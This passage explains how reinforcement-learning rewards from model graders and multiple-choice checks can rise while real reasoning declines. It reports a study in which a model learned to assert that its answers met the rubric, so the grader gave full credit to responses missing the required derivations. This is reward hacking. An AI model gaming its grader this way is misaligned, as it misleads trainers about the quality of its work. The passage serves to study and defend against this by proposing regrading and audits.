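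*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, as training went on, a model increasingly wrote that its response satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the user had asked for was missing. The grader could give such responses high scores. By step 600, all eight responses received full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores no longer distinguished them. The researchers then regraded the responses, instructing the grader to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

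Multiple-choice rewards and model graders fail in different ways. A multiple-choice reward can't be wrong about which letter the model chose, and a trainer can look for shortcuts in the options before training begins. A grader's weaknesses may only appear once the model being trained has learned to exploit them. But a good grader with a reference answer or a rubric checks something the model has written, while a multiple-choice reward checks only the letter and none of the argument for it.

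With either kind of reward, a rising score can hide a decline. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this mathematically. Let p be the share of attempts that a check accepts and q the share of those that are actually wrong. The share that are both accepted and right is p(1 − q). This falls when q rises fast enough to outweigh the growth in p, or in the paper's notation when

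pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ,

where a dot means the rate of change. The same formula applies to multiple choice if an attempt counts as wrong whenever its reasoning is faulty. In the earlier example, 59.5% of attempts earned a point and about a third of those points were spurious, so 40% of all attempts were sound. If training raised the accepted share to 80% but the spurious share of those to 55%, only 36% would be sound. The reward would have risen by 20 points while the model reasoned worse.

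Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the record of attempts and rewards alone whether the accepted attempts are sound, because the check gives the same verdicts either way. Someone has to examine some of the accepted attempts to find out. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and using the results of such audits to adjust the training reversed the decline.

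An audit needn't be large. If about a third of the points are spurious, reading 200 randomly chosen attempts that earned a point would usually give an estimate within 7 percentage points of the true share. A trainer can also ask some of the questions again without their options, which takes less expert time. This can reveal the loss that Liu's team found, in which a model gets better at choosing answers and worse at producing them, but it doesn't check the reasoning.
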